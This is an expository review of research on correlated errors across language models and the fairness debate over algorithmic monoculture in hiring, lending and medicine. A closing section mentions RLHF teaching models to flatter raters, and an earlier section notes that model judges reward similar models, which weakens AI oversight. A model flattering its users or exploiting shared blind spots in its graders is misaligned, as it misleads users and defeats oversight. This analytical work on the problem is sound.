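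### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models allow a much larger comparison because public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two of these leaderboards. HuggingFace's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

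Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Questions on Helm have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, random picking would produce 12.7% agreement, and the actual average was 42%.

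Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75% of the models that err choose one of the three wrong options, and 12.5% choose each of the other two, then two models with independent errors will agree 59% of the time when both err. Tempting options could therefore account for the whole Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates a chance level for each question from the wrong answers of all the models outside the pair.

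A tempting wrong option can mislead several models at once, whether or not they have anything in common, which is a problem for someone who relies on more than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

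Kim and colleagues also examined what predicts whether two models agree on wrong answers. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

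Models from different companies may also be connected in ways that aren't public. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Later studies also find that using models from different suppliers does little to prevent shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families. The average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of standard tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that choosing an auditor from another model family, in order to get independent checks, did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen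 model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

### Simulated hiring with real résumés

Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves. They measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of this correlation must come from mistakes in the human ratings, because if a person underrates a résumé, every model that rates it properly appears to overrate it.

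In the first simulation, several firms have the same vacancy, and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If all the firms use one model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% would get none. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The share was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company or were each company's latest, but still far below 75%.

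These percentages don't measure unfairness, since 20 firms with perfect judgment would also interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. The simulation does show that different language models make decisions that are far from independent.

In another set of simulations, firms filled a fixed number of jobs, as in Peng and Garg's theory of matching markets, and the results mostly agreed with that theory. Applicants got the jobs they liked best when all firms used one model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model.

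But the firms did best with the latest models. These are more alike than a random selection of models, but in this case their greater accuracy mattered more than the loss of diversity. The résumés and job descriptions were real, but no employer made these decisions, and the researchers used their own ratings to decide who was a good applicant.

### A chance-adjusted measure of agreement

If two models are both right 90% of the time, they will agree on most questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

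CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To calculate the expected agreement for questions with m options, let a and b be the two models' average probabilities of giving the right answer. Independent models would both be right with probability ab. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and if they picked among the wrong options at random, they would then agree one time in m − 1. The expected agreement is therefore

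ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

If two independent models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they should agree on about 52% of questions, with both right on 49% and both choosing the same wrong answer on 3%. If two models with this accuracy actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if their final choices differ.

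Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models had more similar errors, in line with what Kim and colleagues found.

Errors in the answer key could contribute to this trend. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors. If 2% of the answers in the key to a two-option test are wrong, and two models err independently on 6% of questions, their recorded errors will correlate at about 0.21. The trend may also be real, since developers increasingly use the same data and learn from each other's methods, but it's impossible to tell the two explanations apart from a leaderboard without checking its answer key.

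### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and shared errors distort the grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right. The judges gave higher grades to models whose errors resembled their own. When the researchers adjusted for the graded models' actual accuracy, the correlation between grade and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

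One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge from another developer does not remove this bias, because a judge favors any model that makes mistakes similar to its own.

Kim and colleagues treated a judge model's own answers as the answer key and found that, on Helm, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model might be right on 60% and miss everything the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will credit the model with 60% + 12%, or 72%. A stronger model that is right on 90% of questions will lose points wherever it is right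 and the judge is wrong. If it misses only questions that the judge also misses, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of them, it will get 80% + 6%, or 86%, so grading by an old model can hide part of a new model's progress.

Current models also share errors when they act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a known correct choice. The three judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were no more independent of each other than three Gemini models were.

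Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to express how much evidence n judges provide when their errors have an average correlation r:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the three frontier judges, this gives an effective number of 1.4. Ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Adding the five open models to a panel of six frontier judges (the three from different companies and the three Gemini models) raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three judges from different companies were more accurate on their own, at 93.3%, although their errors were far less independent.

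Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors before training. The correlation between the models' similarity and the larger model's improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy between the models.

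### Subtracting difficulty

None of the correlations so far shows whether systems fail together because of a common cause or because the cases are hard. Goel and colleagues thought difficulty was unlikely to explain their trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But that check doesn't show how much of the overall similarity comes from some questions being harder than others.

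Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, put difficulty into the baseline. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of Kim and colleagues' paper.) They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated θⱼ, dᵢ and aᵢ from the leaderboard answers and measured the correlation that remained. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, the remaining correlation was much smaller than with the earlier baselines, and for some pairs of models it was slightly negative.

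This does not establish that difficulty explains most of the apparent monoculture, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models whose similarity is in question. With only two equally accurate models, a question that both miss is rated impossible, one that both answer correctly is rated trivial, and one that only one of them misses is rated in between. Difficulty then accounts for every agreement and leaves only the disagreements unexplained, so the remaining correlation is −1 even if the two models share most of their errors.

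Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first analysed 40 random forests, which average many decision trees, and found almost no remaining correlation, although the forests had learned from the same data by the same method. The forests' similarity appeared when they added other types of model to the analysis. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's models on Helm.

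They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of joint failure. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a judgment about what counts as legitimate agreement, and that judgment can't come from the data. For HELM, they conclude that nobody can yet tell whether there is monoculture. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which has a more varied set of models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their accuracy or their strengths by subject. They take this as evidence of some monoculture.

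*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar contrast for 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These are different measures, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the adjustment reduced the correlation. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough answers in common to be included. The paper is self-published, with no sign of peer review, and lists a co-author named "Beacon Bot".

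Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment (interval 0.039 to 0.093). In a separate test, severely conflicting instructions in the prompt made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. Models whose errors look nearly independent on ordinary questions may therefore fail together when given the same bad input.

Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with the small open models rather than the models under study, then recalculated the correlations between the frontier judges to adjust for it. The average barely changed on the main data set (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second one. This is weaker evidence against difficulty than it appears, because the errors of frontier and open judges correlated at only 0.07 on the main data set. The open models' errors are therefore a poor measure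 of what is hard for the frontier judges, and adjusting for them could hardly have changed the average there. Some comparisons may be hard only for strong models.

A further clue comes from questions that every model misses. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A small group of problems that defeat everyone would produce this excess, but it could consist of very hard problems, problems with wrong answer keys, or correct answers that the grading program rejected. (Chen had already regraded all the answers once, because an earlier program had misread long ones.)

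### Errors in the same direction

Numerical answers are more informative than right-or-wrong ones because two models can miss on the same side of the truth or on opposite sides. If a question is just hard, independent guesses should fall on both sides. When the models' errors share a direction, something besides difficulty must be pushing them that way.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are a poor test of whether models fail on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But even perfectly calibrated forecasters can make identical errors. If two forecasters give every event a 70% chance and 70% of the events happen, both are 30 points too low whenever an event happens and 70 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors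 have a correlation of 1, even though neither could have done better without more information.

Estimates of fixed quantities don't have this problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With this tendency removed, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the calculation. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

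Ordinary difficulty can't explain why models err in the same direction. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar texts, or the wording of a question may mislead anyone who reads it. Wrong answer keys are probably a minor factor, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious keys changed the models' common error by only about 5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their data don't identify the cause.

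Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. Combining answers from five models of similar accuracy worked 6.6% better than combining answers from just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

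## Whether being rejected everywhere by the same algorithm is unfair

When several systems share an error, it can harm the same person repeatedly. Cathy O'Neil described one such person, Kyle Behm, in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. As Hedden and Raghavan retell the story, one employer after another rejected Behm, and he later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down because of a mental health condition.

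If that is what happened, Behm had grounds for complaint against each employer, since marking an applicant down for an illness can be wrong in itself. Critics of monoculture also claim that universal rejection can be unfair even when no single rejection is. Testing that claim requires a case without discrimination.

### Why a single arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

Suppose a hiring manager interviews only applicants who wear purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that it wrongs nobody. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that the complaint is best understood as saying that the rule serves the employer's own aims less well than it could. An applicant who objects on this ground is in effect claiming that the employer has a duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman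 see no basis for such a duty.

The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help a rejected applicant, because two applicants are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a firm wants good widget makers and hires only one of two equally good ones, its rule serves that purpose badly.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. An employer can wrong applicants by breaking a promise to use certain criteria, or by rejecting them because of their race, even where race is a statistically useful proxy. In criminal justice, the high stakes create a duty to be accurate, so even a single arbitrary decision can be morally wrong.

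Algorithms pick up arbitrary rules by overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be bad employees, a hiring tool may reject every later graduate. One real system for diagnosing pneumonia from lung scans learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. The system failed outside the hospital where it was trained.

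### When one rule governs a whole sector

An applicant rejected by one employer's algorithm can apply to another employer, but if every employer in her field uses the same algorithm, they will all reject her. Creel and Hellman think this difference matters morally, because losing access to a broad range of important opportunities is a serious harm, and anyone who imposes it needs a justification. Firms have no justification if the rule is arbitrary, and even if it is accurate, the fact that it helps them achieve their aims may be too weak a justification when the exclusion is close to total. Creel and Hellman therefore want decisions to vary more across employers, and they don't expect better accuracy alone to solve the problem.

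They assume that broad exclusion is a serious harm and say that defending this premise would take an article or a book. But they point out that very different moral theories support it, since exclusion can stop people from developing their capacities, deprive them of real freedom, or put them among the worst off.

Bommasani and colleagues develop the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality. In her view, a society is just when its members relate to each other as equals. To take part in the economy as an equal, a person needs education, a free choice of occupation, fair pay and recognition for her work. Companies may rank candidates, and their rankings may often agree, but they shouldn't agree so consistently that some people can't work in a sector at all.

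On this account, rejection causes the relevant kind of harm only when someone is shut out of every job, although Bommasani and colleagues allow that losing most opportunities may sometimes be enough. This harm doesn't depend on algorithms, since someone whom fifty recruiters reject for fifty different reasons is just as excluded as someone whom one program rejects fifty times. Anderson's theory therefore supports an objection to monoculture only if sharing an algorithm makes total exclusion more common or harder to justify.

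Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, start from the structure of opportunities, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach something they value. Fishkin borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of an imaginary society in which only warriors enjoy wealth and respect, and everyone takes one test at sixteen to become a warrior. Even if the test is accurate and every child gets the same training, children with a talent for music or scholarship still have no way to do well.

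A bottleneck is severe if it is pervasive, affecting many people and opportunities, and strict, meaning that people can't get around it. It is legitimate if there is a good reason for it. The warrior test could be perfectly legitimate and still too severe. Jain and colleagues argue that severity alone can justify intervention and should generally take priority.

They also show that a single algorithm need not be a severe bottleneck. In another imaginary society, one algorithm controls all opportunities but gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They count this as pluralism of opportunity, the only kind of pluralism they consider necessary. In their view, having different algorithms, criteria or decision-makers is valuable only if it gives more kinds of people a chance at something they want. The objection to monoculture is therefore to its effects, and Hedden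 and Raghavan dispute what those effects are.

### The same number of jobs, but different people without one

Even if firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, since the runner-up for one job is the top remaining candidate for the next. As in the large market, the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that have one job each, with Firm 1 hiring first.

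C gets no job in one third of cases under both monoculture and polyculture. Under monoculture, the firms share one of six possible rankings, and C misses out in two of them, A-B-C and B-A-C. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 36 possible pairs. C misses out if Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three rankings), which makes six pairs. C also misses out if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which makes six more, for a total of 12.

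The example also shows how separate rankings can exclude a candidate neither firm ranks last. Both firms rank C last in only 4 of the 12 pairs, and in 2 of them neither firm does. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-C-B and Firm 2 ranks them B-C-A, C is both firms' second choice and is not hired.

This answers the claim that monoculture leaves more people out of work, but not all of Creel and Hellman's argument. They ask whether excluding those particular people is justified. The one-third result assumes that all rankings are equally likely, so nobody deserves a job more than anyone else. When candidates differ in merit, as in the large market, the two systems can exclude the same number of people but make different numbers of mistakes.

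In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel also argues that people whom every firm's software screens out could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would get more people interviews. Hedden and Raghavan reply that reaching a human recruiter is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though an interview may bring practice and confidence.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture can leave more applicants without an interview, because one applicant can have many. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, far more applicants got no interview when all firms shared a model than when each firm picked a model at random. The disagreement here is about how much an interview is worth.

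### Whether monoculture endangers whole groups

Critics also fear that a shared algorithm will exclude an entire race or gender. Suppose 90 firms with one job each choose among 100 candidates. A shared ranking leaves a group of ten jobless only if it puts all ten at the bottom. Ninety separate rankings are far less likely to all put the same ten there, but the group can be left jobless even if they don't. As the example with three candidates showed, people can miss out under polyculture without being at the bottom of any list.

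Hedden and Raghavan find that the comparison between monoculture and polyculture depends on what one knows about the algorithms. If one knows nothing, any ten people are equally likely to end up jobless under either system. If every algorithm puts some group or other at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, but polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture will not exclude a whole group, but polyculture might by accident. They consider none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

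But there is some evidence for a mixture of biased and unbiased tools, and in that case the critics are right. In the field study by Kline and co-workers, much of the racial bias came from a minority of firms. Suppose that one tool in ten puts a particular group of ten people at the bottom and the other tools rank everyone at random. If all 90 firms use the same tool, there is a 10% chance that the whole group is left jobless. If one firm in ten uses the biased tool and the others each use their own, this almost never happens, and an average of about 1.3 people in the group are jobless, compared with 1.9 under monoculture.

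Hedden and Raghavan note that monoculture may make discrimination easier to find and correct, since a single ranking determines all the results. This works best for large groups. Creel and Hellman point out that methods for auditing subgroups may ignore those below a certain size, and they are concerned about even one person whom the system always misjudges, whom they call the "algorithmic Job".

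### Whether everyone deserves a chance

Even if monoculture doesn't change the number of people without jobs, it might distribute chances unfairly. A fixed shared ranking makes it certain who will get a job, while under polyculture most people might have some chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take their account of why chances matter from the philosopher John Broome.

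In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it, for example because she needs or deserves it. If two equally needy patients have waited equally long for one kidney, both have a claim to it, but only one claim can be met. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks a slightly weaker claim shouldn't reduce someone's chance to zero, so he recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

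Hedden and Raghavan object that job candidates differ in merit and so have unequal claims, in which case fairness may require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. They say the only reason Broome gives for extending lotteries to unequal claims is that he finds the alternative implausible.

They add that monoculture could be fairer even if Broome is right. If the fair chances for two candidates are 90% and 10%, giving the job to the better one for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. (A shared algorithm can also include randomness, and separate algorithms that hire in a fixed order can produce completely predictable results.)

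The comparison with the coin assumes that the algorithm picks the better candidate. The total difference from the fair chances is 0.2 if the better candidate is certain to be chosen, 0.8 if a coin decides, and 1.8 if the worse candidate is certain to be chosen. On this measure, the algorithm beats the coin on average only if it picks the better candidate more than 62.5% of the time. A good algorithm may reach that accuracy when the two candidates are very different but not when they are similar.

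Jain and colleagues base their other argument for lotteries on this kind of uncertainty. In one standard census dataset, 95% of people have the same recorded features as some people with high incomes and some with low incomes, so no model can reliably predict which group they belong to. A decision-maker who always follows the predicted order treats a guess as a fact. This argument applies even if only the best candidate has a claim, so the objection about unequal merit does not defeat it.

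### The same people year after year

A single year without work is less serious than ten, so monoculture might be unfair if it always leaves the same people jobless. Hedden and Raghavan show that polyculture can do this too, even if every firm completely reverses its ranking:

| | Firm 1 (hires first) | Firm 2 | Without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, year 1 | A-B-C | C-B-A | B |
| Separate rankings, year 2 | C-B-A | A-B-C | B |
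| Shared ranking, year 1 | A-B-C | A-B-C | C |
| Shared ranking, year 2 | C-B-A | C-B-A | A |

B is in the middle of every list and never gets hired. Under a shared ranking, changing who is at the bottom changes who is left out. Polyculture has an extra source of variety, because changing the order in which firms hire can change who gets a job. But if firms judge candidates more accurately under polyculture, they may also choose the same people more consistently.

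The critics' argument requires a shared algorithm whose ranking rarely changes. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible because a decent algorithm will take account of new credentials and recent performance at work. But people without work have no recent performance, so an algorithm that rewards it will respond more slowly to changes among them than among employees. Jain and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which getting one opportunity makes a person more likely to get the next. Separate algorithms that all reward recent experience would have the same effect, but a shared algorithm can also make a persistent mistake, such as the one about Williams College, that no employer ever gets the evidence to correct.

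### Effort, second chances and gaming

People also want to be able to improve their prospects by their own efforts. Someone who fails one interview can usually practise and do better at the next, but not if a central platform scores her once and sends the result to every firm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible shared algorithm would update its scores when people gain qualifications. They also question the value of the freedom to keep trying, since it often favours people with more time and money.

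In one example, half of a country's colleges accept only the SAT and the other half accept only the ACT. An ambitious student can prepare for both exams and apply to every college. If all colleges then accept either exam, any student can apply everywhere after preparing for one, and preparing for both no longer gives access to more colleges. Some students gain from the change and others lose. A single system can also make factual errors easier to fix, since someone whose file wrongly records a bankruptcy would have to correct it only once.

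The opposite worry is that a single algorithm encourages people to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Suppose a trick adds 10 points on one test and nothing on others, while real study adds 3 points on every test. If all firms use that one test, the trick helps more than study. If they all use the average of five tests, the trick adds only 2 points, so study helps more. If five firms each use a different test, an applicant may still prefer the trick, accepting no gain at four firms for a larger one at the fifth. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that concerns about agency don't clearly favour either system, which seems right for their examples, though they have no data on how applicants behave.

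### Decisions without a fixed number of places

Much of Hedden and Raghavan's defence depends on the assumption that there are a fixed number of jobs and one job per person. They extend the defence to college places and, as an approximation, to loans, because lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a lender that can raise more money may lend to everyone below a certain risk of default. In that case, if a shared model overestimates a borrower's risk, she is refused a loan without anyone else necessarily getting one.

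They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Unlike a job, a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't leave fewer for others. Bommasani and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that some applicants must be rejected everywhere if there are too few jobs, whereas it is possible for classifiers to get everyone right.

Without a quota, failure rates simply multiply again, which has both good and bad effects. Suppose each of three clinics misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it and wrongly finds it in 5% of those who don't. Suppose each of three banks turns away 5% of honest customers as suspected fraudsters and accepts 10% of real fraudsters.

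| Outcome after trying all three | One shared tool | Three independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Every clinic misses a sick patient's disease | 10% | 0.1% |
| A healthy patient gets at least one false alarm | 5% | 14.3% |
| Every bank turns away an honest customer | 5% | 0.01% |
| A fraudster finds a bank that accepts him | 10% | 27.1% |

Independent tools protect sick patients and honest customers much better than a single shared tool does, but they cause more false alarms and give fraudsters more chances. A second opinion from the same software only repeats the first, so the case for polyculture is strong where a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary test, but weaker for fraud. Real tools also make overlapping errors, which reduces both the benefits and the drawbacks of using different ones.

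A defendant can't take his case to another court to get a better criminal risk score, so variety among the courts' tools doesn't help him in that case. It could help him later, if he comes before a court whose tool doesn't repeat the mistake. But under Creel and Hellman's exception for criminal justice, he doesn't have to show systemic exclusion, because an arbitrary score can wrong him the first time a court uses it.

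### Drawing lots

Creel and Hellman's main remedy is to add randomness. If ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, one model might find all ten except Juan, and another all except Alice. Each model makes only one mistake, so an employer has no selfish reason to prefer either. If every firm uses the model that misses Alice, she has no chance anywhere. If each firm instead picks one of the two models at random for each decision, the chance that ten firms all reject her is about 1 in 1,000.

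Employers lose nothing by choosing at random among equally accurate models. But this doesn't help if the vendor picks one model at random and sends it to every client, or if all the available models reject the same person. Creel and Hellman warn that models trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes. For example, several image classifiers trained on ImageNet mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. And where the number of jobs is fixed, improving Alice's chances reduces someone else's. Creel and Hellman answer that if errors are unavoidable, it is better to spread them around than to let them all fall on the same people.

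Jain, Creel and Wilson turn Broome's weighted lottery into a procedure that fills one place at a time. In each round, a person's chance is her claim divided by the total claims of everyone still waiting. If three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and there is one place, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. With two places, their chances of getting one rise to about 92%, 78% and 29%.

Suppose five employers each interview one of these three people. If they all pick the strongest candidate, the other two, or 67% of the group, get no interview. If each employer holds its own lottery, the average share without an interview falls to about 26%, but the average claim of the person each employer interviews also falls, from 0.6 to 0.46. Jain and colleagues say that many ways of randomizing have little effect on accuracy. That is plausible when a model can't tell the candidates apart, but a full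 lottery among people whose claims are known to be very different reduces accuracy a lot. The argument from claims concerns goods too scarce for everyone who deserves them, so it gives no reason to decide a diagnosis by lottery.

### More routes and smaller vendors

Fishkin's remedy for a bottleneck is to open other routes around it. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues suggest that employers could look for different skills, give weight to different goals, such as hiring locally, or let applicants explain unusual circumstances. A firm may think it harmless to reject people with gaps in their careers, because it can't see that its competitors reject them too. A parent who took five years off may then be rejected by every employer. Jain and colleagues want the US agency that enforces equal employment law to collect hiring results from many firms and look for such patterns. This requires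 linking records about the same person across companies, which privacy rules may prevent.

Creel and Hellman also propose making it illegal for one company or its algorithms to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue, about twice the share the company had claimed in 2021, so such a limit could affect a large vendor. They mention as a possible model American lawsuits alleging that landlords used a shared pricing program, RealPage, to fix rents. But those cases concern collusion over prices, and an employer that buys the same screening tool as its rivals hasn't necessarily colluded with anyone.

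A limit on market share would also have drawbacks. Few companies can build a good screening tool, and smaller vendors may have less data and make more mistakes. Creel and Hellman admit that a limit might not be enough, because rival vendors may train on the same data. They cite a finding that medical deep-learning systems in the US disproportionately use data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or no data from the other 47 states. Splitting up a vendor that relied on such data would produce several companies with the same gaps in their data.

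## Whether shared alignment methods make AI models fail alike

The companies that develop large AI models each train their own, but they use many of the same alignment techniques, which are methods meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A weakness in one technique could therefore appear in several companies' models, just as rival hiring vendors can have the same gaps if they train on the same data.

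### Four ways to share a cause of failure

The most obvious common cause is the training method. A developer trains a model to predict text, then post-trains it to act as an assistant, usually with feedback on its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method relies on people being able to recognise a good answer. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, RLHF will teach models to flatter, even at companies that share no raters or data.

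Developers can also share the feedback itself, for instance by hiring the same contractor to collect ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model does the rating, guided by written principles. Language models tend to give higher ratings to models that make the same mistakes they do, so if two developers use the same model as a rater, both of their models may learn its mistakes. The same could happen if both developers train on text that a third company's model wrote.

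Shared tests can also make AI models fail alike. Developers fix the faults their tests reveal, so if they all run the same tests, the faults those tests miss may remain in every company's models. The same process can make separately written programs more alike. If several developers hire the same outside evaluator, one mistake by that evaluator can affect them all.

Finally, developers may rely on the same untested assumption, for example that a model's good behavior in training will carry over to situations unlike its training. If the assumption is false, their models could all fail, even if the companies use different methods, data and tests. They might have no warning, because the assumption can hold in every situation anyone has tried so far.

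Models can also share a fault because they have similar capabilities or were given similar tasks. A model can't break into a website by mistake until it is capable of breaking into one. If several companies' models gain that ability at about the same time, they may all start making the mistake then, whatever their training. Two models given the same confusing instructions may also both misunderstand them. When the same fault occurs at several developers, researchers therefore have to check whether similar capabilities or tasks explain it before attributing it to a shared technique.

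### When most models compare time to a river

The best-known evidence that different companies' models resemble each other comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per model to each request. To measure how similar the answers were, they used software to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Two answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

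When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, they used several of the same phrases.

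In the paper's most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues mapped the answers in two dimensions and saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They say the causes are unclear because developers keep their training details secret, but suggest that developers may share data pipelines or may have trained on text that other models generated.

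Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a language model to label the metaphors for time in each of the 750 answers, and found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. The original team also shared 2,150 answers from 43 models with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

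So the description of two clusters seems to be wrong, but correcting it shows even stronger agreement on a single image. The dispute is also partly about wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a claim that the answers "form just two primary clusters", while another version of the paper more cautiously describes two regions that stand out on the map.

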